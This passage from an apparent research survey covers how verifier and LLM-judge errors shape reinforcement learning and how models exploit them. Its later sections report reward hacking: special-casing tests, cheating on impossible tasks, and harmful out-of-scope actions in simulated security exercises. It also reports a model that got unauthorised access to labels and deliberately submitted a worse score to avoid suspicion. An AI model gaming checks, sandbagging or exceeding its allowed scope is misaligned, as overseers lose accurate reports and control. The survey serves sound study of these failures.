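Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run failed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, as the judge. The smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they tested it afterwards on 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses were the same short opening phrase with no answer after it. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

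They then tested a range of judges on ten responses without content: a blank, a few punctuation marks, and generic phrases that introduce a solution. Every acceptance was therefore a false positive. The averages below are false positive rates across all ten responses and five question sets, and the worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
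|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a judge's accuracy on normal responses did not predict whether it had this flaw. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders on normal responses almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement), yet it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses.

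Larger judges didn't always have fewer false positives either. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with few false positives, but the false positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers suggested that a large model tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of with the response. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. The 72-billion-parameter judge's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school word problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, so the explanation is at best partial.

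The prompt may also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time, and they seem to have shown the question only to judges trained for verification.

The retrained judge in the last row was trained on 160,000 ordinary graded responses plus 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. The training data included none of the ten test responses, so the judge's resistance carried over to new cases. Its agreement with human graders matched GPT-4o's. The researchers did not train a policy against it, and doing so might expose weaknesses that the ten fixed responses miss.

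### Step grades as a reward

Process reward models can also reward how a solution looks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a policy on the scores of such a model. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward. In another experiment, a small policy rewarded this way fell from 71% to 31% on school word problems. The labels are another source of error, since about 20% of those in PRM800K, a well-known set of graded steps, are wrong.

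Process reward models have worked better in a narrower role. Agrawal, Liu and Huang, whose work the survey covers, graded attempts with the answer key and consulted a process reward model only when every attempt at a question failed, because the answer key then gives the policy nothing to learn from. This avoided the reward hacking they saw when step grades were the main reward.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

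Rubric training can go wrong because the judge credits a response for criteria it does not meet, or because the criteria omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's grades and the training judge's came from how they applied the criteria.

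Before training, the weak judge's false-positive rate, measured against the panel's majority vote, was 10.3% on medical criteria and 19.8% on science criteria. The stronger judge's rates were about 5%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the policy's apparent gains were not real. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

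HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the response met only some. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single claims might therefore help with either judge, though the researchers didn't test this.

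The team also found a warning sign that requires no panel. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the policy's probability of giving those answers fell when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak judge's reward kept rising to the end.

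### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would miss anything the rubric doesn't mention. To check for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the policy before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

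On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's medical answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics partly explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

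Part of the result depends on whose preferences count. A patient might want the longer answer, and the judges working without rubrics are language models, which favor some kinds of answers over others. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss. Still, each configuration had only one training run, and the link between the rubrics' balance and the decline is a correlation. Retraining with a different balance would directly test whether the balance causes the decline.

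### Why nine judges count as two

Because any single judge has particular weaknesses, evaluators can take a vote among several, which works well if the judges err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

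To measure how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics. If $k$ judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.18$. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

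The panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. On two further datasets, the panel fell 14 and 8 points short of the accuracy expected from independent judges and scored lower than the best single judge. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

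Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the figure was also about two on a test of choosing the better response, which is closer to what judges do in training. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because identifying that judge requires correct labels. The nine judges averaged about 68% individually, so the vote would still gain about four points, on average, over picking a judge at random.

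Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right. The three-model panel in the rubric study would be worth about 1.7 independent judges if its members were as correlated as Kohli's, and it cannot reveal a mistake that its members share with the training judge.

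### The case for using judges anyway

There is no answer key for medical advice, an explanation or a research plan. The realistic alternatives to grading with a rubric are a preference model, human grading of a small sample, or no reinforcement learning on the task. Unlike a single overall score, a rubric lets people read the criteria, see which ones a response met and correct those that cause trouble. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. The stronger judge in the rubric study also produced a lasting gain on HealthBench, even though the panel disliked the resulting style.

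Judges are most useful when they have as little as possible left to decide. In mathematics, this means using rules to accept answers where possible and a judge only for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics. It uses programs to check the criteria they can and shows the judge only the material needed to grade the others. Reference answers also help with writing rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without one.

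*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random subset of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so a policy cannot rely on one template that satisfies the whole list. This may make the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. For work the judge cannot assess well even with a good rubric, researchers are trying methods such as debate, in which models criticise each other's answers before the judge decides.

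## How verifier errors change what a model learns

Answer checkers, test suites and judges all make mistakes. In training, a mistake affects the policy only by changing its next update. For most open reasoning models, that update comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1.

### From verdicts to updates

For each question, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (eight is typical), and the verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$, usually 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each response with the rest of its group:

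$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. If the verifier accepts two of eight responses, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group. If the verifier accepts both a correct response and a wrong one in the same group, they get the same advantage.

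### Why random errors shrink the signal

Suppose the verifier errs at random, with a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average, and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

$J$, known in statistics as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier. Subtracting the group's mean lowers the average rewards for right and wrong answers equally, so the difference between them is still $J$. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ makes the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers $J/\sigma$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of noisy training on this result.

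A verifier with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30% has $J = 0.6$. If the policy gets 20% of its answers right, the verifier accepts 14% of all answers correctly (0.2 × 0.7) and 8% by mistake (0.8 × 0.1), so about 64% of rewarded answers are right. On harder questions, where 2% of answers are right, the same verifier accepts 1.4% correctly and 9.8% by mistake, so only 12.5% of rewarded answers are right.

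On the hard questions, seven of every eight rewards go to wrong answers, but training still moves in the right direction on average. Right answers average a reward of 0.70, well above the overall mean of 0.112, while wrong answers average 0.10, just below it. The noise slows learning much more on the hard questions than on the easier ones because the mistaken rewards also increase $\sigma$. Compared with a perfect verifier, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers shrinks to 58% of its size on the easier questions and to 27% on the hard ones. With eight responses per question, about half of the hard groups contain rewards only for wrong answers. The damage from those groups averages out only if the verifier usually rejects the same wrong answers when they come up again.

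### What J predicts

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of their theory, Rad and colleagues find that it changes during training as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. When $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out and accuracy climbs towards 100%. At zero the policy drifts without improving. Below zero, wrong answers take over. A lower positive $J$ slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, which the researchers sum up as noise affecting the "rate, not fate" of training.

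They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping verdicts at random. The model started at about 13% on unseen problems. After 1,410 steps, it reached 20.8% with $J = 1$, 18.6% with $J = 0.7$ and 13.4% with $J = 0$. With $J = -0.1$, it fell to 0.16%. The runs confirm the change of direction at $J = 0$, but they stopped too early to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

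*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) suggests that extra compute might not make up for noisy rewards. In its experiment, small models trained on school word problems with noisy rewards and increasing numbers of responses per question. They still did worse than models trained with clean rewards, and adding compute brought sharply diminishing returns. False negatives did more harm than false positives in this experiment. Rad and colleagues had found the opposite at $J = 0.3$, where a verifier with only false negatives led to 16.0% accuracy and one with only false positives led to 14.6%. There is probably no general rule about which type of error is worse.

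The gap may last partly because many developers add a KL penalty, a term that pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. Rad and colleagues show theoretically that the policy then settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on $J$, so longer training would not close the gap.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

All of this assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random. A verifier with random errors may accept a wrong answer once and reject the same answer the next time. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the response, such as its format or a word it contains. Most errors in real verifiers are systematic. For example, a test suite that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time.

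Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce doing so. Random errors have no trigger, so a policy can't learn to cause them, and their rates stay the same throughout training. The rates of systematic errors change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them, so a value of $J$ measured before training may be badly out of date a hundred steps later.

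To see what each kind of error does, Egashira and colleagues used a task that can be checked perfectly, sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They introduced one error at a time into the checker and trained two models for 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of new questions each model then answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
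| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random verifier errors lowered Qwen's score only slightly, but they lowered OLMo's by up to 13.5 points within 500 training steps. Systematic false negatives did almost no harm, because the models stopped using the format that triggered them. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic.

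The exploitable false positives were much worse, and their effect depended on the trigger word. With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of an ordinary solution and kept most of their arithmetic skill, but they stopped improving once nearly every response earned the reward. With "python", they wrote code and made up its output because they couldn't run it. Rewarding this habit destroyed their arithmetic skill, since making up output conflicts with getting the sum right.

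### Which triggers a policy learns

Egashira and colleagues measure this conflict with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, it is the average advantage, computed from the true rewards, of the responses $S_t$ that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*.$$

A negative conditional advantage means that responses with the trigger tend to be worse than average. The researchers trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as its trigger. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared before training could reinforce them. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of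 the untrained model's responses and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Training ended at 2% accuracy with "reason step by" and 89% with "let me verify".

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained model would perform. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer false positives than accepting them on both sides, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the checker's error involving that word did it no harm.

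These errors are artificial and come from one arithmetic task, although the same patterns appeared with other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The theory doesn't cover these errors. The policy collapsed with the "python" checker even though the checker had few false positives at the start, so $J$ was well above zero.

### Evidence that noise is tolerable

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the MBPP programming problems and inverted the test results for whole groups of responses, choosing new groups each time. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score on 90 held-out problems stayed within one point of the 89.0% scored without inversion. With 30% inverted, it fell by about two points. The uncertainty range at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a modest loss is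 still possible.

Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average signal is $1-2p$ times its error-free size, which equals $J$ when both error rates are $p$. Inverting individual responses at the same rate did more damage, although the same theory suggests the results should be similar. At 10%, the best score was 86.4% with individual responses inverted and 89.1% with whole groups inverted. Inverting only some of the verdicts in a group changes which responses look better than others, and dividing by the standard deviation can then distort the comparison further.

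*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied even heavier noise in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ is still 0.4, so tolerance for noise depends heavily on the model.

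Both studies used artificial noise. Zhang tested how the errors of a real test suite affect training, in a preregistered experiment (one with its analysis plan fixed in advance). Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks, one with MBPP's original tests and the other with the larger extra set. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but on new tasks the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely.

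The policy also did not learn to make more of the mistakes that earned a reward. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% during training, and the untrained model already made most of the same errors. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes and did not teach new ones. Doubling the number of training steps did not change this, but larger models and much longer runs remain untested.

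### Evidence that it is not

Even in the study by Plesner and colleagues, natural errors could do serious harm. When they replaced the test results with the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 70.4% and then got worse while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 87.1%. Each figure comes from a single run.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found the same split between reward and true performance on a task where they could calculate both exactly. They used small rule-based programs that allow or block an action according to ten facts about the situation. A policy had to explain each decision by citing the facts responsible for it. Only 124,416 situations were possible, so the researchers could compute which facts mattered.

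Training on that exact reward raised the policy's score on new programs from 0.731 to 0.871. A flawed reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation could pass by citing every fact. Under this reward, the policy began to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three were enough. Its score on the flawed reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667. Random errors in reading the citations only reduced the gains.

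A reward based only on the allow-or-block decision failed for another reason. The policy soon got nearly every decision right, so every response in a group earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The researchers could predict the kind of failure before training, but not its severity, which varied between replications. To make the prediction, they had each verifier rank pairs of explanations whose true quality they knew, recorded whether the verifier tended to score too high or too low, and ran a short pilot to see how often the reward reached its maximum.

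The effect of false positives also depends on how many questions accept the same wrong answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications with a checker that accepted the right product and one wrong number for each question. They varied how many questions shared a wrong number without changing the false-positive rate. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When every question had its own wrong number, training cut that share to 2.5%, and accuracy was 97%. When all 64 questions had the same wrong number, the share ended at 16% on average, and accuracy was 84%.

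The difference arises because all the questions train the same parameters. Suppose the shared wrong number is 17. Accepting 17 on one question makes the model more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. The effect disappeared when each question had its own parameters. The 16% average is unreliable, since individual runs ranged from 2% to 56% and the median was below the starting level, but a higher learning rate produced a clear increase in all ten runs. Some errors are therefore much more worth fixing than others. Two repairs that removed the same number of false positives led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

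### Why rising reward cannot settle the matter

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward and correctness move apart. Let $a$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct responses is $a(1-q)$, assuming the verifier never rejects a right answer, and it falls whenever

$$a\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{da}{dt}.$$

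For example, the share of responses the verifier accepts might rise from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward goes up, but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

They also prove that no monitor can detect this from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses and verdicts would look exactly the same if every accepted response were correct. The proof assumes that the monitor knows nothing about correctness except the verdicts. Detection therefore requires a second source of information, such as a person who reads the responses and would notice a page of gibberish.

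### What reconciles the results

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. The flips used by Plesner and colleagues and by Lv and colleagues were random, so the policies had nothing to exploit. Zhang's test suites had systematic errors, but the wrong programs they accepted looked like honest attempts that failed on particular inputs, and no single change would have let the policy pass every task. In contrast, exploits such as adding a long list of citations or the word "python" work on every question.

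Li and colleagues hypothesize that this difference explains why earlier studies disagree, but their evidence so far comes from a very small model. A policy also has to produce a trigger before training can reinforce it, so a larger model might find a shortcut in MBPP that Zhang's models never tried.

Wrong answer keys do a more limited kind of harm, because each affects a single question and gives the policy no general shortcut, though the errors don't average out over time as random ones do. Training on entirely wrong answers lowered performance by more than 9%, according to a blog post by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) that summarises a study by Zhu and Kang. They took their wrong keys from the model's own mistakes. Earlier work had suggested a loss of only about 5%, but the post reports that many of the answers used in that work were in fact right. According to Gupta and Joshi,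 the loss grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

### Correcting noisy rewards

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces the verdict $\tilde{r}$ with

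$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho^+}{J}.$$

With the 10% and 30% error rates used above, the corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.17 for a rejected one. On average, a right answer earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. The correction must be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. Because the correction divides by $J$, it also magnifies chance variation when $J$ is small. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, which makes sense if random errors only rescale the signal.

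The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the main verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the two corrections added between 1.2 and 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes a related method that estimates how often rewards flip and removes the resulting bias. With learned reward models, this method added up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

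These tests covered random flips, format-based false negatives and the natural errors of some real verifiers. On Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an exploitable false positive. Neither method seems likely to help there, since both treat all accepted responses alike, right or wrong.

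When a verifier's errors are exploitable, training needs more information about which responses are correct. Moya and colleagues checked some of the accepted responses and used the results to adjust the training updates. This reduced accepted errors and made a language model's responses correct more often. Egashira and colleagues periodically switched to the perfect checker. Using it every tenth step was enough to overcome most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

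Researchers can also repair the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained on the meaningless responses that had fooled it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search found other responses that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

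### When random rewards seem to work

A verifier that gives rewards at random has $J = 0$, so a policy should learn nothing from it. Gupta and Joshi describe an exception, the "spurious rewards" experiment by Shao and colleagues. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition.

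Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of a response. They argue that clipping strengthened the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Other researchers attribute it to contamination, meaning that the model had seen test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculates that the clipping effect is too small to explain the result, and reports gains in strong models from other families. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question remains open.

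Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the extra problems it got right after training. Changing how one samples from a model can have a similar effect. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the untrained Qwen model answered 20.6% of the sums correctly at the sampling setting they used for training, and 53.3% at a less random one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend comparing any new reward with a random one, and testing on problems published after the model's training data ends.

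### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether correct rewards also mainly bring out what a model can already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If training only makes a model more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large $k$ stays the same or falls.

Some theory supports this view. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a policy that never finds the right answer to a question stays at $p = 1$ forever. They also show that when several approaches are correct, the one most common at the start tends to crowd out the rest, which would lower pass@k. Li and colleagues point to a known result that RLVR with a KL penalty, trained to its optimum, makes accepted answers more likely but leaves the relative odds among them unchanged.

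But the equation treats each question separately, whereas a real policy can learn something from an easy question that helps with one it has never solved. The multiplication experiment shows that what a model learns from some questions can affect its answers to others, although in that case it spread a wrong answer.

In the study by Egashira and colleagues, the Qwen model's pass@16 fell from 93.8% to 91.0% after training with a perfect checker, while the OLMo model's rose from 81.0% to 96.2%. OLMo's gain doesn't prove that it learned a new ability, because 16 attempts can easily miss a solution that the model could already produce, but only rarely. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt has a 15% chance of appearing within 16 attempts and a 92% chance within 256.

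Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested what RLVR adds after a model has learned from worked examples. On synthetic tasks about diagnosing failed training runs, RLVR produced no detectable improvement on familiar kinds of problem and a gain of 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. The study used only 60 training steps and $8.69 of computing, so it is weak evidence about training at the scale of the leading developers.

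Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The model could already do every step some of the time, but a user who had never seen it finish the task would reasonably call that a new ability.

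## When models exploit the verifier

Researchers planted many of the exploitable errors described above, but models also find flaws that nobody planted. Some researchers did not expect this, and Gupta and Joshi mention an earlier survey that described verifiable rewards as nearly eliminating reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That may be true of the compiler, but the reward also depends on tests and instructions that people wrote.

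### What counts as reward hacking

A reward hack is an output that the verifier accepts although it does not do the intended task ($\tilde{r}=1$ and $r^*=0$), and that makes sense only as a way of earning the reward. The second condition separates hacks from other false positives. If the gap in the check were closed, an honest attempt would still be reasonable to submit, but a hack would have no point. This condition concerns the output, so the model need not have planned anything.

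ChatGPT's list program, which returned sorted results only by luck, was therefore a mistake rather than an exploit. It was a normal attempt at the problem that passed the tests despite being wrong.

Overfitting is a different problem from reward hacking. If a model memorises the answers to its training questions, the verifier correctly accepts its answers, and the failure appears only on new questions. With a reward hack, the verdict is already wrong on the training question, and the trick may work just as well on new ones.

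When a task is ambiguous, nobody can tell whether $r^*$ is 0 or 1 until someone decides what the task requires. The Django patches that broke on numeric passwords are an example. A model that chooses the easier reading is hacking only if the instructions made clear that the harder one was intended.

Common definitions are looser. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, counts any action that the designers did not intend but that leads to high reward. Read literally, this definition also covers some honest errors.

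### When the task is impossible

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but one test mistakenly expects 1, 2 and 3 to total 7. A function that returns 7 for that list and adds correctly otherwise will pass. If the developer wanted a function that adds, this is a reward hack, because the special case serves only to pass the test. The special case is there because no correct function can pass, but that doesn't excuse it. The model could have written a correct function anyway, reported the faulty test and accepted the failure.

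The answer changes if the instructions said to make the tests pass by any means. The program then does what the developer asked, and the request is at fault. A model might also add the exception and tell the user. That removes most of the harm to a user who reads the message, but training still rewards the exception because the verifier checks only the test results.

Impossible tasks are useful for measuring cheating because no honest solution can pass. If the instructions specify whether to follow the description or the tests when they conflict, every pass is a hack, and nobody has to judge the programs one by one. The resulting rate measures how often a model cheats when it is stuck, so it will usually be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

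### How often current models cheat

In spring 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the safety report published with the model) gave a cheating rate of 45% on impossible coding tasks. A similar test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a rate of 29%, but it measured how often the model falsely claimed to have completed the task. The two rates can't be used to rank the models, because a model can cheat openly, or fail without cheating and lie about it.

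Later models still cheat, and *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the system cards of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence. After several Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how concerning the 30% is.

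In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (December 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. Anthropic's figures also show a drop. It is hard to know how much of the drop carries over to real work, because a model that recognises an impossible task as a test may behave better on it.

Models can also hide their cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a Claude Mythos system card describing a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for its task. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

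### Lists in place of rules

A model can exploit a verifier without touching the tests or any file it shouldn't. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars and the direction each train travels, east or west. The model has to write a short rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the model's answer to the same trains and checks that it gives the correct direction for each one.

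Some models listed the eastbound trains by name. The list gives every label correctly, so the verifier accepts it, but it contains no rule and could not classify a new train. The instructions asked for the underlying pattern, so the task was not ambiguous.

To detect such answers, the researchers check every answer twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour, length and other features. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list that names "train0" fails because no train there has that name. An answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one is a shortcut. The method needs only the model's final output, so outsiders can apply it to models whose reasoning and parameters they cannot see.

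| Model | Solved, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Nearly all the shortcuts were in the harder half of the puzzles. Letting GPT-5 mini reason for longer increased both its genuine solutions and its shortcuts.

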